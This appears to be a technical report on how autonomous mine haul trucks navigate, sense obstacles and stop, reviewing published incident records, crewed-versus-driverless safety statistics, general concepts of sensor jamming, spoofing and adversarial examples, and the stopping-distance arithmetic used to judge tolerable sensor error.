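# Sensor failure and attacks on autonomous haul trucks: how small errors lead to unsafe manoeuvres

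## How an autonomous haul truck navigates, sees and stops

An autonomous haul truck is a dump truck that carries ore or waste rock around a surface mine with nobody in the cab. It is part of an autonomous haulage system (AHS), which consists of a mine's driverless trucks and the control room, road map, positioning and radio network that direct them. Development began in the mid-1990s, and the first commercial fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008 (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023, *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*). The larger trucks weigh around 500 tonnes loaded. Autonomous trucks steer and brake using satellite positions, a stored map, radio messages, and laser and radar echoes. If dust, a broken part or deliberate interference makes one of these inputs wrong, the truck may brake unnecessarily, leave its lane or fail to brake for a real obstacle.

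The number of autonomous haul trucks has grown very quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 on surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, some of which may still have a driver, so the number running without one on a given day is lower. A year earlier, GlobalData's figure for China was 2,090, according to Mining Technology. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a 2022 world total of about 1,070. By mid-2026, a single Chinese supplier, CiDi, had more than that, with over 1,700 vehicles, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026). CiDi's own count passed 1,900 in August, though *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026) specifies that this counts shipments.

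Most public evidence on the safety of driverless haul trucks comes from Australia, where only a minority of them now work. In 2022 Australia had two thirds of the world's driverless haul trucks and was the only country where Haight and Burgess-Limerick could find detailed incident reports. Two thirds of the trucks are now in China, and the two leading makers in GlobalData's count, Tonly and LGMG, are Chinese.

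### One trip from the shovel to the dump

Komatsu's 930E is a fair example of a haul truck. Komatsu's *930E-5 Dump Trucks* gives an empty weight of about 218 tonnes and a gross weight of about 522 tonnes, so a fully loaded truck weighs more than twice as much as an empty one. Komatsu lists a top speed of 64.5 km/h. Gradients vary by mine, but about one in ten is common for a haul ramp. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reprint an incident summary in which an empty truck was descending a curved ramp of 7 degrees, or about 12 per cent, at 47 km/h.

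*Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining* (Ishimoto and Hamada, 2020) describes how Hitachi Construction Machinery, the authors' employer, divides the work among four systems. A fleet management system picks the destination, such as a particular excavator. A traffic control system turns that order into shorter driving instructions and keeps vehicles out of each other's way. A vehicle control system on board follows the route, and a communication system links the parts and monitors the radio. This design is a compromise between central control and truck autonomy. Putting all control on a central server would make every movement depend on the radio link, while letting each truck choose its own route would weaken coordination across the fleet. Ishimoto and Hamada warn that configurations and functions differ between manufacturers.

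The truck cannot move until the control system assigns it a permission line, the stretch of road for its next movement. In a 2018 account of the Hitachi system, Hamada and Saito trace the method to railway signalling. The software divides each route into sections and gives each section to one truck at a time. The truck drives within its section without communicating with the control room, and near the end it requests the next section. If permission does not arrive, it stops within the section it holds. Where two routes merge, the truck with permission for the merging section goes through and the other waits.

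Hitachi chose this method to save radio capacity. Hamada and Saito estimate that, under the same communication conditions, it supports 50 driverless trucks and 125 crewed vehicles, compared with 29 and 73 for a method that tracks every position continuously. It saves capacity by using less frequent position reports, which also gives the control room fewer chances to catch a wrong position. The permission line keeps trucks apart only if each one is where its own estimate places it, and it contains no information about a fallen rock or a person on foot.

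A human usually takes part in loading. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* describes an excavator or shovel operator who marks the loading point on a touch screen and releases the truck when it is full. The truck then drives along its assigned route to a crusher or a waste dump. Hitachi's test site in Queensland had three kinds of dumping point: a crusher, flat ground and the top of a bank, where the truck tips its load over the edge and has the least room for an error in position.

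### Keeping to the lane

The truck gets its position mainly from satellite positioning (GNSS), of which GPS is one system. A receiver times the signals from several satellites and computes its position from those times. This is accurate to a few metres, which is too coarse for a truck that has to pass another on a haul road. Corrections from a base station reduce the error to centimetres. The station sits at a surveyed point and computes its position from the same satellites. The difference between its computed and surveyed positions reveals errors that the truck's receiver shares. The station sends the corrections by radio, so the precise position depends on a local radio link as well as on the satellites.

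An inertial measurement unit fills the gaps between satellite fixes. It measures acceleration and rate of turn, and software adds these up over time to estimate changes in position and heading. Measurement errors add up too, so a constant error of 0.05 m/s² in acceleration becomes a position error of 2.5 m after ten seconds (half the acceleration error multiplied by the square of the time). Wheel odometry calculates distance travelled by multiplying the number of wheel turns by the circumference of the tyre. It drifts more slowly, but gives the wrong distance when a wheel locks or spins on a wet ramp. It also needs a heading from another source, and a one-degree error in that heading puts the estimated position almost 90 cm to one side after 50 m of travel.

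Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, giving more weight to whichever source is more reliable at that moment. GNSS keeps the estimate from drifting over minutes, and the motion sensors smooth it over seconds. Hamada and Saito describe Hitachi's trucks as using GNSS and an inertial unit, and Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* lists GPS and gyroscopes for Komatsu's. Wheel odometry is common in driverless vehicles, but neither description mentions it, so an assessor has to ask whether a given truck has it and what the software does with it.

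The controller compares the fused estimate with the stored route and steers to remove any difference. If the estimate is one metre to the left of the truck's true position, the controller steers the truck one metre to the right of the route, while the truck is recorded as being exactly on it. An out-of-date map causes much the same error even when the position estimate is correct.

### Detecting what is on the road

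Position and permission cover what the control system already has on record. For everything else the truck depends on sensors that detect objects directly.

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the range, and a pulse takes about two thirds of a microsecond to travel 100 m and back. Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022) describes a unit with 64 lasers, more than a million pulses a second, and a cylinder that turns at 600 revolutions per minute, or ten turns a second. That gives about 100,000 pulses per turn, or some 1,560 for each laser, so neighbouring pulses are about 0.23 degrees apart. At 100 m the gap between them is about 40 cm, and one or two columns of points would land on a person standing there. A truck at 47 km/h moves 1.3 m between one sweep and the next. *Vehicle Autonomy to Ecosystem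 Intelligence* (Anti, Frimpong and Raza, 2026), a review of perception in surface mines, lists thin point coverage at range and the small size of pedestrians among the main difficulties.

Radar sends out radio waves, here with a wavelength of a few millimetres. The delay of the echo gives the range, and the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed directly, which a single sweep from LiDAR of the kind described above does not. These radio waves also pass through dust much better than laser light. However, radar is worse than LiDAR at separating objects that lie in similar directions, so two neighbouring objects can merge into one echo. Anti and colleagues cite open-pit work in which LiDAR and radar together steadily detected obstacles 30 to 40 cm in size at 60 m on unpaved roads.

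A camera records brightness and colour over a grid of pixels. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer it or a second camera has to supply it by triangulation. Camera images do have the detail that helps a trained model tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone. It is hard to establish how many working haul trucks rely on cameras. Anti and colleagues call camera-based detection dominant among the visual methods in current systems, but in the same review they call LiDAR the primary safety-critical sensor. Hamada and Saito list only radar and laser as obstacle sensors, as does Komatsu. This matters because much of the published attack research concerns cameras on road vehicles, and such an attack cannot change the braking of a truck whose obstacle detection uses no camera.

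### Crewed vehicles and the messages they send

Crewed excavators, bulldozers, graders, water carts and light vehicles share the site with the driverless trucks. The AHS locates them mostly by radio. Each carries a GNSS receiver and a transmitter, and the site awareness system broadcasts the vehicle's position and shows its driver where the driverless trucks will go. In the Hitachi design, the traffic control system also projects a buffer area ahead of each crewed vehicle. If that area overlaps a truck's permission line, the driver gets a warning and the truck gets an instruction to slow or stop.

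Ishimoto and Hamada add a second arrangement, in which the crewed vehicle transmits its position directly to nearby trucks over a separate radio system. Each truck compares this position with its own and limits its speed when the vehicles are close. The transmitter also has a stop button for the person in the crewed vehicle.

The truck therefore relies on radio messages as it does on sensors, and a missing message can have the same effect as a blind sensor. If a light vehicle's transmitter is dead, switched off or out of range, the vehicle is missing from the truck's map and the software has nothing to slow down for. If its designers built in the function, the truck can raise an alarm when a signal it was receiving stops, but it cannot do so for a vehicle that never began to transmit. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a case from 2018 in which a worker restarted a halted truck and drove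 it into the path of another before the restarted truck had begun to broadcast its position. A message with a wrong position is arguably worse, because the map then shows the vehicle in the wrong place and leaves its true location empty. In either case, LiDAR and radar may still detect the vehicle, but later and only in direct line of sight.

### What makes the truck stop

According to Ishimoto and Hamada, the truck stops when a sensor detects an obstacle, the truck strays from its route, the software finds a malfunction, the next permission fails to arrive, or somebody on site presses a remote stop. Stops also vary in force, and the Western Australian summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reprint distinguish medium from critical braking. In the 7-degree ramp case, the truck applied medium braking when it lost traction and critical braking once it had left its programmed path. Hitachi's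 autonomous trucks use the same stability controller as its human-driven ones to try to limit wheel slip, sideways skidding and pitching, but the controller cannot increase the grip available from the road.

Hitachi arranges its protections in four layers. The mine supplies two, one consisting of rules and training and the other of barriers and signs. The manufacturer supplies the control and safety layers. The control layer includes permission control, route tracking and obstacle detection, so LiDAR and radar belong to it. The safety layer is a small set of functions, chiefly the speed limit near crewed vehicles and the remote stop, which should work even if the whole control layer has failed. Ishimoto and Hamada reason that a single failure in the control layer does not immediately raise the risk, as long as the safety functions still work.

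The reasoning is sound for a crewed vehicle with a working transmitter. It is weaker for a person on foot or a vehicle without a transmitter, because the automatic speed limit never applies and only the stop button is left, which somebody has to press in time. The safety functions have their own radio, but the speed limit still depends on the positions of both vehicles, so a disturbance that shifts GNSS positions across the site could affect it as well as ordinary route tracking. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several supposedly independent protections together. Ishimoto and Hamada acknowledge that the manufacturer's layers are designed on the assumption that the mine's own layers are working, and that the system's functions cannot ensure safety alone.

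### How a mine differs from a public road

A mine is in several ways an easier place to drive than a city. Nordqvist points out that one operator controls the roads, the traffic rules and the loading and dumping points, that routes repeat, and that everyone with access can be trained. Regulators build on these conditions to recommend precautions that a city could not match for robotaxis. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to separate driverless from crewed fleets where possible and to provide an alternative route for people not involved in the driverless operation. It also asks mines to audit any equipment they supply themselves, including radios and positioning systems.

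Separation is often partial in practice, however. Ishimoto and Hamada accept that crewed vehicles may be among the driverless trucks at any time and that physical isolation is difficult. Early adopters mostly kept crewed haul trucks apart from driverless ones, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that more recent installations mix the two. Caterpillar, a manufacturer, similarly says that the trucks follow predictable routes but share them with others whose behaviour is unpredictable.

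The surroundings are harder too. Trucks raise dust from loose ground, and in extreme cases it cuts LiDAR's detection range by more than half, according to Anti and colleagues. The road moves as the excavator advances, and lanes near the excavator can switch from one side of it to the other. Mines spray the unsealed haul roads with water to control dust, which can leave them slippery. Neither the map nor the obstacle sensors described above measure grip, so a person usually has to enter a lower speed for a wet section. In the Canadian oil sands, Caterpillar had to develop a way to recognise ruts in soft, snowy roads, because a truck that treated a rut as an obstacle and stopped could get stuck.

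Because of these differences, only some research on cars applies to haul trucks. The physics of a laser pulse or a satellite signal is the same in a pit as on a motorway, but a result that depends on lane markings, traffic lights or a camera trained on city streets may not apply on a haul road. Research on cars also leaves gaps, because a car has no permission line to lose and few road experiments include a vehicle that more than doubles in weight halfway through its trip.

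### Wrong readings and their causes

A perturbation is a change in a sensor's output, natural or deliberate, that does not correspond to a change in the world. For example, a change in LiDAR returns is a perturbation when dust drifting across the beam causes it, but ordinary sensing when a boulder has rolled onto the road.

A perturbation of the obstacle sensors can make the truck's perception miss a real object (a missed obstacle, or false negative) or report an obstacle where there is nothing hazardous (a phantom obstacle, or false positive). Reducing one type of error can increase the other. Caterpillar's expert recalls that its trucks used to stop nearly 200 times a day for dust, a phantom obstacle, and credits machine learning for the fact that they no longer even slow down for it. The company gives no figure for how often the same software discards the echo of a real object, which a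 safety assessor also needs.

The two basic ways to interfere deliberately with a signal are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the signal so that the receiver loses it. A jammed GNSS receiver can't give a position, and the software can usually detect the loss. Spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver treats as genuine, so a GNSS receiver gives a wrong position that looks normal.

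Learned models, such as the neural networks that classify camera images or LiDAR points, have a weakness of their own. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make the model fail. In symbols, the worst change d* is

d* = arg max L(f(x + d), y), over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the original sensor reading, f is the model, y is the correct answer and L measures how wrong the model's output is. The bars denote the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel, and e is the limit on that size. The formula gives the change, no larger than e, that most increases the model's error.

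A simple case shows why a tiny e can be enough. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Random noise of size e on every pixel mostly cancels out, and its typical effect on the total is about 100 times that of a single pixel. An attacker can instead shift each pixel by e in whichever direction raises the error, so nothing cancels and the effect is 10,000 times that of one pixel. Real networks are more complicated, but for the same reason they can perform well in noise and still fail under a much fainter computed pattern. A good record in dust therefore does not demonstrate resistance to attack. The formula assumes that the attacker can set the numbers entering the model, whereas a physical attack at a mine has to pass through a lens or an antenna and work on a moving truck. An attacker in the field also does not have to keep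 the change small.

Perturbations have three types of cause. In a fault, a component no longer works as specified, such as a cracked LiDAR window or a loose antenna cable. In environmental degradation, the component works as specified but the conditions interfere with it, as when a pit wall blocks part of the sky from a GNSS receiver. In an attack, a person deliberately causes the wrong reading.

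The truck may be unable to tell these causes apart from the reading alone. A GNSS receiver that loses its satellites produces much the same output whether the cause is a broken cable, a high wall or a jammer. If a transmitter's signal stops arriving, the cause could be a flat battery, a hill in the way or interference on its channel. When two causes would produce the same data, telling them apart requires other information, such as a reading from a second sensor that works on a different principle or a report that every truck in the same corner of the pit lost its position at once.

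A truck has to slow or stop when a sensor input is unreliable, so for the next few seconds it may not matter whether dust, a fault or an attack is the cause. However, the cause greatly affects estimates of risk. Engineers can measure how often a cable fails or how many dusty hours a site has in a year, and if two faults are independent, they can multiply the two rates to find how often both occur together. An attacker can disturb two sensors at once, repeat whatever worked, and wait until a loaded truck is on a wet ramp, so the risk from attacks can be high even if sensors rarely fail in normal service.

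## What the incident records show

Western Australia's mine safety regulator publishes short summaries of incidents that companies report to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks. In 18 of them, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and made the truck brake, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten more, a truck lost traction on a wet road, and in another ten, a mechanical or electrical part failed. The rest include a lightning strike, a smoking tyre and three incidents in which a person was driving the truck.

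*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, *World Safety Journal*, 2022) covers only one mine, but in much more detail. It classifies 998 truck incidents from the mine's internal records for financial years 2014 to 2018, when the mine was replacing crewed trucks with driverless ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine. Driverless trucks account for 432 of the incidents. That is eight times as many as the public database contains for the whole state over more than 11 years, because mines have to report only some types of incident to the regulator.

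Neither source separates wrong sensor readings from correct ones. To find out what part the sensors played, an assessor has to check in each case what the truck detected, what it did next and which protection failed.

### Crewed vehicles in the truck's path

During a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers what it was for. The driver of an oncoming water cart had a display for monitoring the truck's assigned path, but realised too late where the truck was going to avoid it. The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The collision significantly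 damaged the truck and caused the driver minor injuries.

The truck's sensors detected the water cart, but the protections that should have acted earlier had already failed. WorkSafe WA attributed the collision to inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system, and to the water cart driver's incomplete awareness of the truck's path. The truck would have passed a test that checked only whether it could detect a water cart, so the test also has to establish how early the truck detects one that is about to cross its path. Pascoe and colleagues report that mines in the state did not introduce software that predicts crewed vehicles' paths until after the collision.

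Several other cases that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reprint involve the display in the crewed vehicle. In March 2016, a water cart driver saw a driverless truck on the display, decided there was enough room and drove on. The truck was approaching from the cart's offside, which impaired visibility. It braked when it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and it hit the cart. In June 2019, a light tower was shining into another water cart driver's windscreen. The driver checked the display, misread a truck's position and stopped three metres from it. In a third case, the driver of a light vehicle was looking at the display between the front seats instead of the road. The vehicle and the truck stopped about four metres apart.

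In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection and passed within ten metres of a truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, and they point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone. The driver did not report the incident, which was discovered only through replays from the truck.

### Restarting after a lost connection

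On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one at low speed. The back corner of the moving truck hit the other's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. No people or crewed vehicles were involved. Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said in a statement quoted by CIO that "this was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system."

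Press reports, including *Not so autonomous* on Mining.com, linked the collision to a dropout in the Wi-Fi between the truck and the control centre. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a more detailed newspaper account, in which the reversing truck stopped when it lost its connection. When the connection returned, the truck detected the parked truck with its LiDAR and stayed where it was, but then reversed into it.

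If this account is right, the LiDAR detected the obstacle and something later allowed the truck to move. Neither Gaines's statement nor the regulator's one-sentence summary identifies the cause. The company's denial is compatible with a network dropout if "the autonomous system" means only the software on the truck, and if that software followed its rules. But the network is part of an AHS, and a truck that drives into an obstacle it has already detected has failed in the ordinary sense of the word. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it clear that there was some kind of error involving the Wi-Fi link. Gaines also cited 24.7 million km of safe travel by Fortescue's driverless trucks since 2012, but that record does not explain why this truck moved.

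In December 2019 a lost connection at another Western Australian mine put two people at risk. According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state department then responsible for mine safety, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and some vehicles lost their connections. The AHS projects a safety bubble around any vehicle that loses its connection to hold trucks back, so two driverless trucks nearby stopped, although they were still connected. Staff thought these trucks had lost their connection and sent two operators to drive them away.

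Workers then switched off the vehicles in the area, as instructed. When they switched off the last one that had lost its connection, its bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their previous task, sounding two horn blasts. One operator got into one truck's cab and took control. The other operator had to move out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks did not detect a person about to board, so their own sensors could not replace the bubble. The operators had not noticed the status lights, which showed that the trucks had halted temporarily in "exception mode" and had not been suspended. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. Six years later, in December 2025, a lubrication worker in Canada boarded a driverless truck without the required protection, according to the Government of British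 Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025).

The Queensland case happened at the Goonyella coal mine, where a driverless truck was in position to reverse towards an excavator when communications failed. *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports that the excavator operator then lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. While the operator was on the way back, communications returned and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not move the boom in time, and the truck hit it, damaging a hydraulic cylinder. The operator was unhurt.

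Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the incident involved no equipment defects. The inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the incident a failure in safety systems. Both descriptions can be true, since equipment without a defect can still restart at a dangerous moment. The published account does not include the truck's sensor data. A truck must back up close to an excavator to be loaded, so software that stopped the truck for every large object behind it would make loading impossible.

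In all three cases, the trucks stopped when communications failed, and the danger came when they started again. Assessors who test how trucks respond to losing the signal should therefore also test how they respond when it returns, with people and vehicles in different places than before the outage.

Two of the three cases also involved reversing, which haul trucks do routinely to load and dump. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that obstacle detection works poorly in reverse and that trucks have hit obstacles behind them as a result. They learned this from site visits and interviews, not from the database, so they cannot give a rate. Pascoe and colleagues add seven incidents in which trucks reversed into piles of dumped material. They also describe trucks reversing over windrows, the banks of earth that mark an edge, that nobody had surveyed into the map. The truck detected the windrow,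 but a person overrode the detection, sometimes because the map showed nothing there, and the truck continued to its dumping point.

### Sliding out of the lane

At about 11 pm on 16 March 2019, after heavy rain, two driverless trucks collided on a haul road at Jimblebar. Mining.com's *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that one was empty and travelling at about 14 km/h, and the other was loaded and travelling at about 27 km/h. According to the regulator's summary, the empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the loaded truck's path. No one was hurt. BHP blamed the rain and later received an improvement notice, as reported in *BHP issued with improvement notice over Jimblebar crash* (Australia's Mining Monthly).

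The permission line could not prevent this collision because it cannot stop a sliding truck. The published accounts do not include what either truck's obstacle sensors detected, but they do show that speed control failed. Both trucks were well below their normal top speed but still travelling too fast for the available grip.

Jimblebar already had a history of such slides. Of the 432 driverless truck incidents that Pascoe and colleagues classified, 190 were lane breaches, in which a truck left its assigned lane. Wet and slippery roads were the most common hazard, with 116 incidents across all types. A driver can see that a road is wet, slow down and warn others by radio, but the driverless trucks relied on traction control and on speed limits set by people.

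The slide often started with a sudden command to slow down. Trucks stopped immediately when they lost the network connection, which frequently took them out of their lanes. In the early days, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone would immediately cut its speed from 60 km/h. A number of trucks also braked and slid out of their lanes when objects suddenly appeared to their sensors. Tyres can supply only a limited force, so hard braking on a wet road may leave too little for steering.

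Pascoe and colleagues explain that the trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle without a transmitter, so a tumbleweed could trigger the same emergency response as a car. They do not report how many slides began this way or describe a particular one. They list 47 incidents in which the hazard was a detected obstacle, such as a rock or windrow, but only 14 incidents of the type "object detection", in which a truck identified an object and stopped suddenly. At least 33 of the 47 must therefore have been classified as another type. Many were probably lane breaches, but the paper does not break down incident types by hazard.

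This matters for assessing phantom obstacles because stopping, the usual safe response to a doubtful reading, sometimes caused the dangerous manoeuvre at Jimblebar. A February 2016 incident in the public database illustrates how this can happen even without an obstacle. A truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, then returned and stayed in it for about 45 m. When it left the lane again, an automatic stop made it brake heavily. It slid another 20 m and came to rest about 4 m outside its lane.

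More recent records from British Columbia suggest that the problem persists. The provincial government reports that in the week to 2 February 2025 an empty driverless truck made an emergency stop at 54 km/h and left its lane, but does not give the reason for the stop. Three other driverless trucks slid into the oncoming or opposite lane that week. Later in February, a driverless truck descending a ramp at only 8 km/h slid about 100 m and hit another that was waiting. The province's summary for the week of that collision lists three more driverless trucks that slid or spun, including one that slid 45 m backwards.

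The Government of British Columbia reported that a driverless truck veered off course on a wet road in September 2025 and stopped in the opposite lane. In February 2026 a driverless truck spun out on a ramp and slid backwards, and the following week two loaded trucks slid, one into the oncoming lane. These incidents come from a handful of weekly summaries and are not a full count. Crewed trucks also slid in several of the same weeks, so the summaries cannot establish that automation made slides more likely. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also consider it unknown whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than crewed ones.

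### Comparisons with crewed trucks

The comparison most favourable to autonomous trucks comes from Rio Tinto, whose autonomous sites had about 0.27 truck collision near misses per million truck hours, against 2.76 at its crewed sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who published the figures, caution that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the crewed sites in other ways. Roads, training and reporting habits could all affect the result. A comparison within one region would be fairer, but it is becoming harder to make as the share of crewed trucks shrinks. When Haight and Burgess-Limerick wrote, about 82% of Rio Tinto's iron ore trucks in Western Australia were autonomous. By August 2026 the share in the Pilbara, the state's main iron ore region, was over 90%, according to the magazine MINE.

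BHP reports 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its non-autonomous mines, and credits driverless trucks for the difference. This is also a comparison between different mines. Across its Western Australian iron ore business, BHP reported a 65% fall in events that could have killed someone between financial years 2018 and 2022. It was running an anti-collision programme for mobile equipment at the same time, so the fall does not measure the effect of automation alone.

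Two published comparisons for Jimblebar seem to contradict each other. Pascoe and colleagues report in their abstract 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks and 968 for crewed ones, a difference of about 11%. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite the same paper but report that the mine's rate fell from 590 to 51, or by more than 90%.

In the full paper, 866 and 968 are the averages for each type of truck over the whole period, and only these two figures directly compare driverless trucks with crewed ones. The fall from 590 to 51 is in the annual rate for both types combined, between the first and last years. That rate also reflects other changes at the mine, including a large increase in operating hours.

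The annual rates were 589.1, 857.9, 723.6, 540.0 and 51.0. The rate rose in the second year, then fell, and by the fourth year it was 8% below the first year's. Almost all of the improvement came in the last year, when the rate fell by more than 90%. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the reduction to more hours and fewer incidents, but do not explain why it was so abrupt.

The two sets of figures are also inconsistent. The paper's overall average of 921.4 incidents per million hours is higher than the rate in any single year, which is impossible for an average of those rates weighted by hours. The rates for crewed and driverless trucks imply about 1.08 million hours in total (566 crewed incidents divided by 968 per million, plus 432 driverless incidents divided by 866 per million), but even at the highest annual rate, 998 incidents would take 1.16 million hours. At least one set of figures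 must therefore use different hours or incidents, or contain an error, and the paper does not say which. Until someone resolves this, neither the 11% nor the 90% is a sound basis for a safety case.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper, nevertheless cites the larger figure, the 90% fall, as an example of markedly lower collision risk. But the rate covers all truck incidents, including back injuries to drivers and damage from excavators, not only collisions. *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, McNinch's presentation from the US government's mine safety research programme, also uses Jimblebar as an example of reduced collision risk, so much of the public case for automation depends on one mine.

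The injury figures are more convincing. Pascoe and colleagues found 136 driver injuries among the crewed truck incidents and three injuries to technicians among the driverless ones. The hours implied by their rates give about 230 injuries per million hours for crewed trucks and six for driverless trucks. Automation removes the driver from the vibration, jolts and falling rocks that cause many of these injuries, so one would expect a large reduction.

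For lane departures, however, driverless trucks had 190 breaches, or about 380 per million hours, while crewed trucks had 20 recorded slides, or about 34 per million hours. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the AHS has the exact position of each truck's lane and can record every departure, while a driver who drifts a metre to one side is unlikely to report it.

Reporting can also distort the comparison in favour of driverless trucks. Pascoe knew of incidents that did not appear in a search of the mine's health and safety records, and found that staff had filed many driverless truck incidents as "financial". With nobody in the cab, a collision may look like property damage. A comparison that counts only safety incidents would miss these events, even though the same manoeuvre could kill someone in a light vehicle.

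### Attacks and other gaps in the records

None of the individual incidents described here is a publicly confirmed attack on a truck's sensors. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list cybersecurity breaches among the new risks of automation, but none of the incidents they quote is deliberate. Pascoe and colleagues' list of hazards at Jimblebar does not include deliberate interference. This is only weak evidence that attacks have not occurred, because a jammed radio link could look like an ordinary dropout. Pascoe and colleagues count 38 incidents involving lost communications without giving the cause of each. Nothing in their paper suggests that any of them was hostile, but the incident types alone cannot rule out an attack.

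Regulators' summaries contain even less technical detail. The Western Australian ones rarely explain why an obstacle detection system failed, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick found when they looked at driverless drill rigs that had hit other vehicles. The summaries they reprint usually omit the truck's model and software version, which sensor detected an object, and at what distance. The 53 incidents cannot be converted to a rate without operating hours. British Columbia's summaries do not name the mine, and its categories make driverless trucks hard to count. In early 2025 the regulator filed incidents of driverless trucks sliding under headings it also used for crewed vehicles. It had introduced an "Autonomous" label by September, but did not use it for the truck that slid backwards in February 2026.

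Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined 91,957 US injuries and near misses from 2010 to 2020. A word search found 76 that seemed to involve automation, but none involved automated mining equipment.

The records are also likely to leave out missed obstacles more often than phantom ones. When a truck brakes for a phantom obstacle, it can log the stop, but a missed obstacle may leave no trace unless there is a collision or somebody sees a near miss. An assessor who finds many unnecessary stops and few missed obstacles therefore can't conclude that a truck's sensors err on the safe side. Replays revealed the light vehicle that passed within ten metres of a truck in 2018, and engineers recovered data from the truck that slid on the 7-degree ramp in 2017. Comparing such data from the mine with an independent record of where vehicles and people were could reveal obstacles that the truck failed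 to detect but did not hit.

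## Calculating how much sensor error a truck can tolerate

WorkSafe WA blamed the 2014 water cart collision partly on the truck's speed and response time, but gave neither the response time nor the distance at which the truck detected the cart. An assessor needs both numbers to work out how late or how wrong a detection can be before a truck hits something. The calculation takes only a few lines, but realistic values for the brakes and the road are harder to find.

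### Stopping on a downhill ramp

A truck travelling at speed v covers vT metres during the total delay T, which runs from the moment an obstacle comes within detection range until the brakes take hold. If the truck then slows at a constant rate b, it needs v/b seconds to stop and averages v/2 over that time, so it covers another v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

S = vT + v²/(2b)

On a downhill ramp with slope angle a, gravity pulls the truck forward with an acceleration of g sin a, where g is 9.81 m/s². The rest of its weight, proportional to g cos a, presses the tyres onto the road. The usable braking coefficient m is the retarding force as a fraction of that pressing force, which gives

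b = g(m cos a − sin a)

If m is no larger than the gradient, for example 0.10 on a 10% ramp, the truck does not slow down at all.

As an illustration, if m = 0.3, a truck descending a 10% ramp at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) slows at 1.95 m/s², and braking alone takes about 32 m. If m = 0.2, the truck slows at half that rate and needs about 63 m. On level ground, the same loss of grip would add only about 10 m to the braking distance.

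Now suppose the truck detects an obstacle 0.4 s late, with no margin left. It travels 4.4 m further before braking and, with m = 0.3, hits the obstacle at √(2b × 4.4), or about 15 km/h. The impact is this fast because a braking truck loses much of its speed in the last few metres. Overestimating grip is worse. If the software allows 32 m for braking but m is really 0.2, the truck hits the obstacle at about 28 km/h, even though it detected the obstacle on time.

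The term vT assumes the truck holds its speed during the delay. On a downhill ramp, this requires the retarder, which controls descent speed through the drive components, to keep working until the brakes take over. *Guidelines for Mine Haul Road Design* (Tannant and Regensburg, 2001) reproduces a more cautious formula in which the truck speeds up until the brakes act. A brake lag of 2.5 s would then take the truck from 40 to 49 km/h and add about 18 m to the stopping distance at m = 0.3.

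### What the brakes can do

The brakes and the tyres' grip on the road each limit m, and the lower limit applies. For the brakes of a loaded truck, MSHA's *Haul Road Inspection Handbook* (1999), written for US mine inspectors, treats 0.30 as a reasonable average. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) assumes the same deceleration, 0.3 g, in its brake-test table. *Design of Surface Mine Haulage Roads*, a 1977 US Bureau of Mines manual by Kaufman and Ault, derives 0.3 from stopping limits set by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). None of these figures is a field measurement, and all three documents draw on SAE standards, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

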